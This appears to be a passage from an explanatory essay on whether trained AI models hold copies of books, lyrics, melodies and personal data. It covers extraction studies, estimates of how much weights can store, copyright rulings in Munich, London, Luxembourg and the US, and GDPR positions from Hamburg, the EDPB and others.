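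In all these tests, the tester supplies half of every window, so rebuilding a book this way requires already having most of it. For *Harry Potter*, Cooper and colleagues instead gave Llama 3.1 70B only the first few words and let it continue from its own output, adding a numbered chapter heading each time it stopped at the end of a chapter. It generated a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match. The opening words and headings contain too little information to reproduce a novel, so the text must have come from the weights. The researchers call this an extreme case, unlike most of the books they tested.

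### Books in commercial models

In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tested whether they could extract books from four commercial models despite the models' refusals and filters. They supplied only a short opening, usually a book's first sentence or two, and counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. They recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Gemini and Grok continued the book when simply asked, while Claude and GPT-4.1 refused at first. The settings differed between models, so the percentages can't be used to rank the models by how much they store.

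Most runs on other books recovered 10% or less, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced over 94% of four books. The runs recovered nothing from a novel published in July 2025, after all four models had been trained. A low percentage can still be a lot of text, since 4.0% of *Harry Potter* is about 3,200 words. GPT-4.1 wrote at length in the manner of *A Game of Thrones*, with the right characters and events, but none of it matched the book closely enough to count as recovered text.

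A dispute later in 2026 shows how much depends on the length of a match. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on some books and tested them on others. They report that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book, with single runs of more than 460 words. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, accepts the long runs but rejects the percentages. The percentages include any match of five words or more, collected from 100 outputs per passage, whereas the usual minimum is 50 tokens. Each prompt also contained a summary of the passage, so a model could have produced short matches from words in the summary. Cooper wanted the same procedure run on books published after the models were trained. Liu and colleagues measured chance overlap using unrelated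 books and found it far lower than their results, but this doesn't show how much the summaries contributed.

Their own breakdown by length partly settles the matter. When they fine-tuned on one author and tested on others, coverage averaged 48.5%. Matches of five to nine words made up 76.6% of that, and matches of 50 words or more made up 5.6%, so only about 3% of an average book met the stricter standard. Some books were far above that average. GPT-4o produced 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in runs of 50 words or more, which a summary can hardly explain. Cooper went public partly because people planning copyright suits were asking about the study, and it matters a great deal to them whether the figure for their own book is 3% or 69%.

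### How much fits in the weights

A large language model's weights, like Stable Diffusion's, are far too small to hold all the training data. How much they can hold depends on how many bits each weight can store.

Morris and colleagues based their estimate of about 3.6 bits per weight on models with between 100,000 and 20 million weights. They trained the models on random strings of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token held 11 bits and each string 704. As they added strings, the total amount memorised rose and then levelled off at a ceiling roughly proportional to the number of weights. Doubling the precision of each weight from 16 to 32 bits raised the ceiling only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so most of the extra precision was not used for storage.

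Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured facts rather than wording. They trained models on biographies of up to 20 million invented people, each with a birth date, an employer and four other attributes, and calculated how many bits a model needed to answer as accurately as it did. The models stored about 2 bits per weight after 1,000 presentations of each fact, and about 1 bit after 100. Junk text in the training data also reduced the capacity for useful facts, by a factor of 20 when there were seven parts junk to one part biographies and each fact was presented 100 times.

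The number of bits a weight can store varies between experiments. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 bits per weight with random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports 2.0 bits per weight for one of the adapters it measured, which are small sets of extra weights that developers add to a finished model. That adapter's true capacity may be higher. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits per weight for language models. A better training method might store more, so all of these figures are lower limits in this respect.

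At 3.6 bits each, eight billion weights hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size trained on 15 trillion tokens, which leaves one bit for every 520 tokens. If a good predictor needs 3.32 bits per token for ordinary prose, storing all the training text would take about 6 terabytes, some 1,700 times that capacity. Extrapolating from tiny models and random strings to a large model and real text is risky, but the text wouldn't fit even if the model could use all 16 bits of every weight, for a total of 16 gigabytes.

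*Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* is about 100,000 tokens long, so at 3.32 bits per token it takes up about 42 kilobytes, roughly one hundred-thousandth of the model's capacity. If the model stored nothing else, it could hold about 87,000 books of that length. That is less than half of Books3, so the model can't contain the whole collection, but it could contain any given book in it.

Capacity does limit how much a model can keep of a typical passage. Morris and colleagues trained models on larger and larger sets of web text without duplicates, and the extraction rate on training text fell until it nearly equalled the rate on unseen text. They attribute the remaining successful extractions to generalisation. Cooper and colleagues object that the unseen text may have had near-duplicates in the training data. Even if Morris and colleagues are right, their result applies to passages that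 occur once in a very large dataset, not to a popular novel that is copied and quoted many times.

### Why success counts for more than failure

Cooper and colleagues (2026) paired four books from Books3 with later books by the same authors and tested both on Llama 3.1 70B. After they removed quotations from older works, no 50-token continuation in the later books had a *p* above about 10⁻²¹. A continuation that the model produces once in a thousand tries is therefore about 10¹⁸ times more probable than the most probable one in the later books. That gap is too large for coincidence to be a serious explanation, even when books share a style, a genre and a cast of characters.

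Such a match doesn't show where the model got the text. Phi 4 could produce Bible verses quoted in Coates's book without having been trained on the book. Liu and colleagues searched two large collections of web text for their longest extracted passages. About 90% of the passages over 150 words had no exact match, but only about 13% had no match when the researchers ignored case and punctuation.

Failure to extract a text is much weaker evidence than success, because a model can store text that it never outputs. In the same paired test, 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* scored above anything in Dan Brown's later book, which is good evidence that the model had memorised those parts. Yet only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 tries per passage. At the bottom of the range, where *p* is 10⁻²¹, a 95% chance of extracting a passage would take about 3 × 10²¹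 tries, or nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand tries a second.

The choice of query can matter just as much. Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token openings, and nearly 80% with 800-token openings. GPT-4.1 refused to continue past the end of the first chapter of *Harry Potter*, but Ahmed and colleagues point out that a refusal doesn't show that the later chapters are missing from the weights.

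Fine-tuning can also hide text that was easy to extract before. Liu and colleagues found that the original version of Llama 3.1 405B reproduced runs of up to 2,680 words, and that coverage, in their sense, reached 92%. In the version Meta had fine-tuned to follow instructions, coverage was between 10.5% and 24.5%. It rose again to between 49.7% and 80.3% after further fine-tuning on novels by Haruki Murakami, who wrote none of the books in the test. Five-word matches inflate all these percentages, but they can't easily explain such a large fall and recovery.

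Training can leave clear traces of a text that extraction tests miss. In some experiments by Morris and colleagues, the extraction rate was zero, but they could still tell training passages from new ones, with a score of 0.97 out of 1, just from the higher probability the model assigned to the training passages.

*Killer Instinct*, one of the four Books3 titles in the paired test, was in the training data, but only one of its continuations scored above its control. The model may have memorised almost none of the book, or it may have memorised passages that it does not reproduce when prompted with 50-token openings. Limited capacity makes the first explanation more likely for most books, but does not establish which is true of this one.

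## When is a trained model a copy? Copyright rulings in Munich, London and Luxembourg

Copyright gives authors control over the copying of their works. If a model that has memorised a work counts as a copy of it, the developer who makes the weights and anyone who downloads them need a licence or a legal exception, even if nobody ever prompts the model for the text. Otherwise, authors can still object to copying during training and to particular outputs, but not to the weights themselves. More than a hundred lawsuits over generative AI and copyright are pending, but Lemley and Cooper (2026) note in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* that courts paid little attention to the weights until the Munich and London rulings of November 2025.

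### The argument that weights are copies

The argument has three premises:

1. A lasting physical record of a work is a copy if people can perceive the work from it, using a machine if necessary.
2. People can get the work out of the model.
3. Neither chance nor the prompt explains why it comes out.

If all of this is true, some part of the model must hold a lasting record of the work. Training on the work changed only the weights, so the weights are a copy.

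The principle that a copy can be readable only by machine is old and fairly secure. A novel saved on a hard disk is a copy, even though nobody can read it by looking at the disk. EU law gives authors control over reproduction "by any means and in any form", and the US Copyright Act's definition of copies includes objects from which people can perceive a work "with the aid of a machine or device". So a developer can't defeat a copyright claim just by pointing out that the weights don't look like text.

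Without the premise about chance and the prompt, the argument would also imply that Microsoft Word is a copy of *Hamlet*. In Lemley and Cooper's example, Word contains every letter used in the play and displays the whole text if someone types it in.

A court could accept all three premises and still reject the conclusion, because copyright law traditionally requires a work to have a stable form. A model may hold enough information to produce a work only occasionally, and the court could find this too unreliable to count as a record of the work.

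### Munich: lyrics, then melodies

The Munich Regional Court accepted the whole argument in *GEMA v OpenAI*, the song lyrics case of 11 November 2025. GEMA collects royalties for songwriters and composers in Germany. Verfassungsblog (2025) explains that the court used German law's usual broad definition, under which a physical record is a reproduction if it makes the work perceptible, even indirectly. Mondaq's *German and UK courts diverge on whether AI models infringe copyright* stresses that simple prompts reliably produced identical or nearly identical lyrics.

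The court left open whether the parameters hold the lyrics as such or only "reflect" them, considering the question irrelevant. According to MediaLaws' *GEMA v OpenAI*, the resulting theory is that a model can be a reproduction if it can regenerate the content on request. The court thus treated being a copy as a disposition, which the weights have whether or not anyone asks for the song.

It is reasonable to treat a model as containing a copy of lyrics that it reproduces so easily. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* quotes a passage according to which the tokens of memorised content often have probabilities close to 100%. With probabilities that high, a model will often produce a whole verse word for word, which a model that had never seen the song would almost never do.

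OpenAI also relied on an exception in EU law for text and data mining, which allows people to copy works to analyse them for patterns, trends and correlations. According to *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025), the court applied the exception to copies made while preparing the training data, but not to the training of the model itself, because lyrics that remain in a finished model no longer serve any analysis. Authors can normally opt out, and OpenAI argued that its datasets respected website owners' machine-readable instructions. Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI memory is fragile garbage lasts forever* points out that whether OpenAI had followed them stopped mattering once the court found reproductions in the model.

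The order covers both the model and its outputs. If OpenAI keeps reproducing the nine lyrics in either, it faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, or imprisonment, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. OpenAI has appealed.

On 31 July 2026, the same court extended its reasoning to music in *GEMA v Suno*, a decision that is not yet final. Suno's service generates songs from written prompts. GEMA's prompts contained the lyrics of existing songs but no melody, so a recognisable melody in the output, unlike the lyrics, could not have come from the prompt. GEMA submitted identical prompts between 4 and 176 times per song.

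Suno argued that GEMA had provoked the outputs. Conventus Law reports that the court understood steering to mean evaluative or suggestive prompts that push the model towards a particular result. Repeating the same prompt doesn't do that, because the input, parameters and probabilities stay the same. After ruling out both steering and chance, the court held that one matching output per work was enough.

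The court was right that repeating a prompt adds nothing to it, but choosing the best output afterwards does help the claimant a little. Picking one output from 176 supplies about 7.5 bits of information about the tune (log₂ 176). If a melody takes two bits per note to encode, 20 notes take 40 bits, so selection could explain only a small part of an exact match. The true margin may be smaller, because a tune can be recognisable without matching note for note, and the rhythm of the lyrics makes some melodies more likely than others. A model trained without the songs but given the same lyrics would have been a good comparison. The court's finding also partly reflects how Suno ran its defence. Suno had neither engaged with the studies in evidence nor offered another explanation, so the court refused to commission an expert opinion.

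The court compared the weights to MP3 and JPEG files. These formats also store a song or a picture as numbers, discard some of the detail and need a program to turn the rest back into sound or an image. The comparison supports treating weights as a possible form of record, but it doesn't show that a model reproduces a work as reliably as an MP3 file, which plays the same song every time.

GEMA lost another claim against Suno because the songs were so hard to retrieve. EU law also gives authors control over making their works available for members of the public to access when and where they choose. A listener who may need 176 attempts to get a song can hardly choose when to hear it. In the OpenAI case, by contrast, the court had treated the output of memorised lyrics as communication to the public as well as reproduction, according to Okoń's *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models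 Under EU Law*. In Suno's case, the number of prompts needed determined whether the company had made the songs available, but not whether its model contained them.

### What the critics dispute

The legal scholar Andres Guadamuz first responded to the OpenAI ruling in TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI*, calling parts of the reasoning helpful and others unconvincing. In TechnoLlama's *An end to the input output dichotomy in AI copyright*, he makes his main technical objection. He argues that weights contain statistical patterns and that it is inaccurate to treat these as copies.

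The statistical patterns in a model's weights can be specific enough to determine a text. Lemley and Cooper point out that many English sentences could begin with "Mr. and Mrs. Dursley", yet Llama 3.1 70B gives overwhelming probability to the one that opens the first *Harry Potter* book. No general feature of English explains this. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang called ChatGPT a "blurry JPEG" of the web. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, refine the comparison by adding that some parts of the picture are much less blurry than others, and that the memorised parts can be perfectly sharp.

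Another criticism is that the Munich court was unclear about where copies occur. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* divides the process into at least five stages. Collecting texts and splitting them into tokens creates ordinary copies on disks and in memory, but these are separate from the finished model. This is a fair warning against calling every stage "training". It doesn't settle whether the finished model also contains copies, and deleting the original files doesn't remove anything from the weights.

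The most interesting objection comes from Haviv and colleagues, who argue that text extracted from a model is poor evidence of what the model itself holds, because prompts and prior knowledge help reconstruct it. They compare extraction to reconstructing a picture from a brain scan. The scan may hold information about what a person saw, but a recognisable image appears only after another system has interpreted it. Lemley and Cooper reply that no separate system reconstructs the text, because the model under study generates it.

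Their reply is convincing when a short opening prompts the model to produce a whole novel, but much less convincing when the prompt is gibberish found by a search program. Extraction can therefore support the Munich argument only with controls on the prompt. Lemley and Cooper also say that valid procedures must rule out the prompt as the source.

### London: a model with no copy in it

During the trial, Getty dropped its main claim against Stability AI, which concerned training, after admitting that there was no evidence of training in the UK (Tobitt, 2025, *Getty vs Stability AI copyright ruling UK*). It then relied on the UK's ban on importing or distributing an "infringing copy". An article made abroad can qualify as one if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright.

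Getty did not argue or prove that Stable Diffusion had memorised its photographs. The remaining dispute was whether an article could be an infringing copy if it "never contains or stores those copies", in the judge's words as quoted in Barry Sookman's *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty* (2025). The judge held that it could not, so the model was not an infringing copy even if Stability had copied the photographs while making it.

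The judge accepted something close to the Munich court's starting point, explaining that an article becomes an infringing copy when it contains a copy and stops being one when the copy is gone. But the rest of the Munich argument could not be applied without evidence that people could get the photographs out of the model, and there was none. Taylor Wessing (2025) also reads the ruling to mean that arguments about memorisation don't help a claimant who can't show that the model contained a copy at some point.

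The two rulings therefore seem to differ mostly because the claimants had different evidence. GEMA would also have failed in Munich if it had sued over the photographs from the London case and shown no outputs that matched them. If Getty had produced close copies of its photographs from simple prompts, the London judge would have faced a question that the judgment didn't need to answer.

Part of the difference may still come from the law. Mondaq notes that the two countries define reproduction differently. The London judge relied on the absence of stored works, while the Munich court found it enough that the parameters "reflect" them. No English court has had to choose between these approaches, but a judge who gave most weight to the London experts' agreement that the weights store no pixel values could reject a claim that a Munich judge would accept on the same evidence.

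Getty's appeal may not bring that choice any closer. Getty argues that an "infringing copy" need not involve an actual copy, and the High Court judge who gave permission to appeal said the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models". If Getty is right, a model trained abroad on unlicensed works could be an infringing copy of every one of them, whether or not any trace of that work could be extracted from it. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*, and seems not to have ruled by early December.

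Taylor Wessing (2026) suggests the court might also reach the same result as the trial judge for different reasons. A win for Getty could be narrow, because the weights enter the UK only when somebody downloads them, whereas the web-based version runs on servers abroad. Stability might therefore avoid liability by keeping the model on those servers, even though British users would get the same pictures from the same weights.

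### Luxembourg: a case about retrieval

Because the reproduction right and the data-mining exception both come from EU directives, the Court of Justice in Luxembourg could settle when a trained model counts as a copy, for Germany and the rest of the EU. Its first case on generative AI is *Like Company v Google*. Like Company, which runs Hungarian news websites, alleges that Google trained its Gemini models on articles from those sites and that the Gemini chatbot reproduced the articles between June 2023 and May 2024. A Budapest court referred four questions, two of them about training.

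Maciej Szpunar, an advocate general at the Court, gave his opinion, which does not bind the judges, on 3 November 2026. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he advises the Court to declare both training questions inadmissible. One reason is that there is no evidence that Google used Like Company's articles to train the models. The other is that the special right of press publishers covers only online uses of their publications, and training is not one.

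The rest is mostly about the system around the model. Gemini can search the web while answering a question and use news articles it finds. Szpunar thinks that retrieving and reusing articles this way infringes publishers' rights in certain circumstances. A chatbot could do this even if its weights contained nothing from the articles.

The *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) also discusses "the trained model in itself" when considering whether training involves reproduction. But this is among the questions that Szpunar regards as hypothetical. He discusses them to assist the Court, warns that some of his views are only provisional, and reserves the right to refine them in later cases. If the judges follow his advice on admissibility, they won't need to decide whether the weights are a copy, and the appeals against the two Munich decisions will proceed without an answer from Luxembourg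 in this case.

### The United States: an open question

Section 101 of the US Copyright Act defines copies as material objects in which a work is fixed "by any method now known or later developed". The fixed form must also be stable enough for people to perceive or reproduce the work "for a period of more than transitory duration". Weights last for years, so they are stable enough, but a court still has to decide whether the work is fixed in the weights or they are only a means of producing it.

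Lemley and Cooper show that the wording won't settle this. The Act defines a work as fixed when its embodiment is made "by or under the authority of the author". Read literally, that definition means only authorised copies are copies, so nobody could infringe by making one. Courts have sensibly ignored this problem for decades, which means they already rely on more than the text.

Older cases reached different results. One appeals court found that a living garden was too changeable to count as fixed. Another found that map files for a video game infringed copyright because they specified how to build new levels from the game's stored artwork, even though the files contained none of that artwork. Lemley and Cooper think courts would probably treat the randomly generated planets in the game *No Man's Sky* as coming into existence only when a player arrives. None of these examples quite fits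 a language model, which can generate new text and also repeat a particular book.

According to Lemley and Cooper, the US Copyright Office reasoned in its May 2025 report that weights are fixed in a tangible medium, so anything they contain is also a fixed copy, and it cited no case in support. This reasoning applies only once someone has shown what the weights contain.

The best-known rulings have not examined whether a model's weights are a copy of the works it was trained on. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge dismissed as "nonsensical" the writers' claim that the Llama models were infringing adaptations of their books. In 2025, a later ruling in the same case treated copying books for training as fair use, an American defence that depends on factors such as the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the court considered whether Llama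 reproduced the books because this bore on harm to the market, but did not analyse the weights as copies.

Newer decisions do not change the legal position. In May 2026, a New York federal court in *Justice v. Uncharted Labs* rejected the claim that a model's outputs were adaptations of songs merely because the developer had trained the model on those songs. The Third Circuit appeals court ruled against a defunct legal research startup, but Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the judges emphasized that it was not a generative AI case.

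If a US court found a copy in the weights, the developer could still argue fair use. If that defence failed, the court could order the infringing copies destroyed, as *The New York Times* has requested in its case against OpenAI and Microsoft. Companies that publish their weights would also face more claims than those that keep them private, because every download would be another copy. Lemley and Cooper see no good policy reason for treating open models more harshly. Lemley has represented defendants in several of these cases, including Meta in *Kadrey*, though he had no clients as of July 2026.

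### Can being a copy depend on the number of prompts?

Lemley and Cooper expect US courts to decide that a model contains a copy of a work if and only if someone can extract the work with relatively little effort. Llama 3.1 70B would then contain the first *Harry Potter* book, since a few opening words are enough to regenerate nearly all of it. It would not contain Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*. When the researchers prompted the model with the novel's first few sentences, its output included the name of the hero, James Stark, which was not in the prompt, but the text did not match the book. The model had evidently learned something about the novel, but copyright does not protect facts such as a character's name.

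The hard cases lie between these two. For some works, a researcher may have to repeat a prompt hundreds or thousands of times to get the text. Lemley and Cooper think the model probably does not contain a copy of such a work in the legal sense, even though it has memorised the work in the technical sense. They compare the model to a tree with a branch for every possible continuation. If 999 attempts give new text and one gives the book, nobody would say that the model had stored the 999 new texts in advance, so they find it odd to say that it had stored the book. On this view, the weights hold ingredients that become a copy only when the program combines them in the right way. The song that took the most prompts in the Munich case, 176, might be close to this category.

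In *The Files are in the Computer*, Cooper, who also wrote the later paper with Lemley, and Grimmelmann suggest a different approach, asking readers to imagine a jukebox that picks records at random. If it holds 1,000 records, it plays a given one about once in 1,000 attempts, but that record is always inside it. A closer comparison for a language model would be a box with one record and a pianist who improvises 999 times out of 1,000. The improvisations are new every time, but the box still contains the record. Cooper and Grimmelmann conclude that the probability that a model produces a near-exact copy has to be high enough to rule out coincidence.

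This seems the better account of what the weights contain. A model trained without the book could improvise as well as the first model, but it would have practically no chance of producing the book, so even one success in 1,000 rules out coincidence. Lemley and Cooper acknowledge that in such a case the successful attempt looks different from the others, but they argue that the law may require more than memorisation. They may well be right about how courts will read the Act.

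A rule based on the number of prompts would be hard to apply, though, partly because the number depends on the software that runs the weights. Beam search, a common method, keeps several of the most probable continuations at each step instead of drawing a single token at random. According to Lemley and Cooper, it can often retrieve a nearly exact passage with one prompt when random sampling would produce the exact text only once in 1,000 attempts. The weights are identical in both cases, so a developer could not stop them from being a copy by changing how the program picks tokens.

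The number of prompts also depends on how much text the claimant asks for. If a model gives each correct token a probability of 87.1%, it will reproduce a 50-token verse in full about once in 1,000 attempts, but a 300-token song of six such verses only about once in 10¹⁸. It would be strange if the weights contained each of the six verses but not the song. A court would have to choose a length of text before choosing a number of prompts. It might choose the verse, since copying a substantial part of a work can infringe copyright.

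Extraction methods keep improving, and Lemley and Cooper accept that the legal answer may change as it becomes easier to get works out of a model. This is less paradoxical if being a copy is a disposition, because a better query reveals what the weights could already do. But a developer could then release a model after careful testing and learn years later that it had been distributing copies of somebody's novel.

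The effort needed to retrieve a work could still matter elsewhere in the law. Lemley and Cooper suggest that courts might treat a copy as too trivial to infringe if users can hardly reach it, although this would extend existing doctrine. The Munich court did something similar in the Suno case when it rejected the claim that Suno had made the songs available to the public. Someone who needs thousands of attempts to get a novel from a chatbot will probably find it another way, which is a good reason to award the author less, or nothing, for the copy in the weights. Lemley and Cooper would go further and limit copyright to copies that reach people, so the author could sue over the chatbot's output but not over the model.

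## When does a trained model hold personal data?

Privacy law protects some facts that copyright does not, such as a date of birth. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to organisations that process personal data, and processing includes storage. If a model's weights hold personal data, every company that keeps a copy of the weights needs a legal basis for doing so. The people concerned may also have a right to see that data and have it corrected or erased.

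Under the GDPR, any information counts as personal data if it relates to a person who is "identified or identifiable". A person is identifiable if somebody could work out who they are by means "reasonably likely to be used", given the cost, time and technology available. For example, a library card that shows only a number is personal data for anyone who can look up the number in the library's records.

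Copyright courts compare a model's output with an original work. In privacy law there may be no original to compare it with, and an exact match isn't needed. A loose paraphrase of a medical record still relates to the patient, and a false statement that someone has been to prison still relates to that person. The GDPR's definition of personal data also takes into account the effort needed to find the information, which scholars have so far only proposed for copyright law.

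Extracting a personal fact from a model is weaker evidence of storage than extracting a long passage, because a short fact is easier to guess. A model that had stored no birth dates and guessed them at random from an 80-year period would be right for about one person in 29,000. A correct date therefore carries about 15 bits of information, compared with 166 bits for the 50-token passage in the earlier example.

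### Hamburg's argument that models hold none

In July 2024, the data protection commissioner of Hamburg, known as the HmbBfDI, concluded that large language models store no personal data. The argument in the HmbBfDI's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* has four premises:

1. Models handle text as tokens, which are only fragments. The name Mia Müller becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and none of these pieces contains information about her.
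2. The weights record general patterns, such as how often "ller" follows "Mü".
3. Information relates to a person only if it has a targeted link to that person, as an exam script or a vehicle identification number does. Fragments and general patterns have no such link.
4. Extracting personal data from a model takes disproportionate effort and may be illegal, so the law should not count it as a means of identification.

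The third premise matters most. If nothing in the weights relates to anybody, it makes no difference how easily people can query them, and the fourth premise is only a fallback.

On this view, a company can keep a language model on its server without processing any personal data. People cannot demand access to data in the model itself, or have that data corrected or erased, but they keep these rights over the prompts and outputs of a chatbot built on the model. Other companies may still use the model even if its developer broke the law during training. The Danish data protection authority had taken a similar view in October 2023, when it compared models to statistical reports.

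### Testing the argument on a famous birth date

Vischer's *Language models with and without personal data* (2024), an analysis by a Swiss law firm, gives a simple counterexample. OpenAI's GPT-4o answers 14 June 1946 when asked for Donald Trump's date of birth, even when people query the model directly instead of through ChatGPT.

The first premise is true, but it applies to every kind of storage. The papers in a filing cabinet contain only letters of the alphabet, and a hard disk contains only ones and zeros.

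The second premise holds for most of what a model learns, but not for this date. No general pattern in English makes 14 June 1946 a more likely birthday than 15 June 1946. The question contains Trump's name and no part of the date, so the weights must supply the date. A model can hold this date even though, as the HmbBfDI correctly points out, no key can restore the whole training set the way a key can restore an encrypted file.

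The third premise fails because the prompt provides the link to a person. Vischer treats it as a means of identification, like the records that connect a library card to its owner. Lokke Moerel and Marijn Storm, two lawyers writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, dispute the same premise for a different reason. Under 2007 guidance from EU regulators, information can relate to someone through its content, its purpose or its likely effect on that person, but Hamburg considered only content. Moerel and Storm accept that models do not "store" personal data in a technical sense, but argue that a model can still be personal data because people use it to answer questions about named individuals.

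This argument is broader than it needs to be. A program that made up a birthday for every name it received could also harm people, though it would hold no information about any of them. Trump's birth date meets the content criterion anyway. The comparison with a statistical report fails because nobody can query such a report with a person's name, a reason Moerel and Storm also give.

For a famous person, the fourth premise is false, since one ordinary question is enough to extract the data. The HmbBfDI says confirming an extraction requires access to the training data. It dismisses the $200 figure for one known attack because it leaves out the attackers' expertise and time, and the work of comparing the results with nine terabytes of text. But anyone can check Trump's date of birth in an encyclopedia, without the training data.

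After the Munich ruling on song lyrics, Simmons & Simmons defended Hamburg's position in *Do LLMs actually store data?* (2025). The firm argues that training and prompt together produce an output, and that a model, unlike an MP3 file, has no fixed output. Both points are fair in general, but the date in the answer about Trump stays the same when the wording of the question and the temperature change, so neither point explains where that date comes from.

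The example shows that at least one language model holds personal data, but not that any model holds data about Mia Müller. Trump's date of birth appears in a huge number of documents, while most people's appear in few or none, and Vischer thinks that models retain only the small share of personal data that appeared often in their training data. The firm supports this by noting that GPT-3 takes up 350 gigabytes but was trained on about 45 terabytes. This argument is weaker for personal data than it was for books, because the birth dates of 100 million people, at 15 bits each, would fit into about 190 megabytes, not counting the information needed to link them to names.

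### When Europe's regulators would call a model anonymous

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, rejected any general rule in December 2024. According to the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and regulators have to decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. They should accept that it is only if two likelihoods are "insignificant" for any person whose data the developer used in training:

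- the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about that person directly from the model, including by probabilistic methods
- the likelihood that someone could obtain such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident

Regulators judge both by all the means that the developer or anybody else is reasonably likely to use, including people who were never supposed to have access. A model that only staff use may therefore need less testing than one that anyone can download. Some models can't be anonymous, such as one fine-tuned to imitate a particular person's voice.

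The developer has to produce evidence that the model contains no personal data, whereas in the London copyright case Getty lost partly because it had no evidence that its photographs were in the weights. If the regulator can't confirm that the developer anonymised the model effectively, it may find that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance. The EDPB also rightly treats a model's resistance to well-known attacks as evidence only that it resists those attacks. Output filters may lower only the risk from queries.

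The EDPB gives no number for "insignificant", and a risk that is tiny for each person can be large across everyone in the training data. Suppose a developer trains a model on data about a million people, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of exposure. The probability that at least one of them is exposed is about 63%. The phrase "for any data subject" seems to refer to each person's own risk, although a regulator could reasonably worry about the combined risk.

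A model can also fail this test without storing anything about the person who complains. The EDPB counts inaccurate information as personal data, including a model's statistical inferences. If somebody's name appeared in the training data and the model later generates a made-up birthday for them, a user has obtained personal data through a query, even though the date was never in the weights. "Not anonymous" therefore means the model poses a certain risk to people, and storage is only one possible source of that risk.

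Germany's federal data protection commissioner, the BfDI, took up the same problem in its *Consultation on the data protection-compliant handling of personal data in AI models* (2025), which uses "memorisation" more broadly than researchers usually do, to include reproductions that are not word for word. The BfDI also asks whether every prompt involves processing the personal data in the weights, even if the answer isn't about any person.

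The two-number memory shows why this question is hard. Looking up its second key uses both weights, and both would be different if nobody had stored the first pair. But the first pair's share of the weights, (3, 4), adds 2.4 − 2.4 = 0 to the result. If this lookup counts as processing the first pair, a chatbot processes Trump's date of birth when someone asks it for a cake recipe, and the GDPR applies to practically every use of the model.

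California's legislature chose a simpler rule. Assembly Bill 1008, in force since January 2025, amended the state's privacy act to list formats in which personal information can exist, including compressed files, encrypted files and AI systems "capable of outputting personal information". The wording sets no threshold for how much effort it takes to get the information out. Because it refers to systems, it could also cover a chatbot that finds someone's address through a web search, even if the weights don't contain it. But the privacy act excludes publicly available information, so Trump's date of birth would probably not count, even if a model gives it reliably.

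### Can the same weights be personal data for one company and not another?

Vischer argues that the same model file can contain personal data for one company and none for another. A company that uses a language model only to translate technical manuals has no reason to ask it about people, so on this view the file contains no personal data for that company. The file does contain personal data for the provider of a public chatbot, which has to expect questions about politicians and film stars.

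The EU's highest court has since applied this kind of reasoning to ordinary data. In *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025, an EU agency that deals with failing banks had collected comments from a bank's former shareholders and creditors. It passed some of these to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names, and only the agency could match the codes to people. The Court of Justice held that such data is not automatically personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. The comments remained personal data for the agency, which had those means, so it had to tell the commenters that it might share their comments.

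A letter written in Polish contains the same words whoever holds it, but only some people can read it. Similarly, whether training has left 15 bits about Trump's birthday in the weights is a technical question with the same answer for every user. Whether those bits are personal data depends on their relation to the people who might use them, so the same weights can hold personal data for one company and not for another.

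The comparison with Deloitte fits language models only loosely. Deloitte could not get the names without the agency's help, whereas an employee of the translation company can type a question about Trump at any time. Vischer concedes that anyone can write any prompt, but relies on people's lack of interest in doing so. This is plausible if the company has built the model into a program that sends it only manuals, but much less plausible for weights on a public website, because some of those who download them will ask about people. Vischer also accepts that a company may be disclosing personal data if it gives the file to someone with the knowledge and interest to extract that data.

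European regulators are moving towards a relative definition of personal data. According to *It's all 'relative'* (Chatzitheodorou, 2026), the European Data Protection Board's draft guidelines on anonymisation allow the same data to be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another. The Board accepted comments on the draft until 30 October 2026.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR's definition of personal data in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Data would not count as personal just because someone could use it to identify an individual. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states rejected this change in the negotiating position they agreed on 21 October 2026. The Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, had also objected to it. So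 for now, companies that want to rely on a relative definition have to base their case on the court's rulings.

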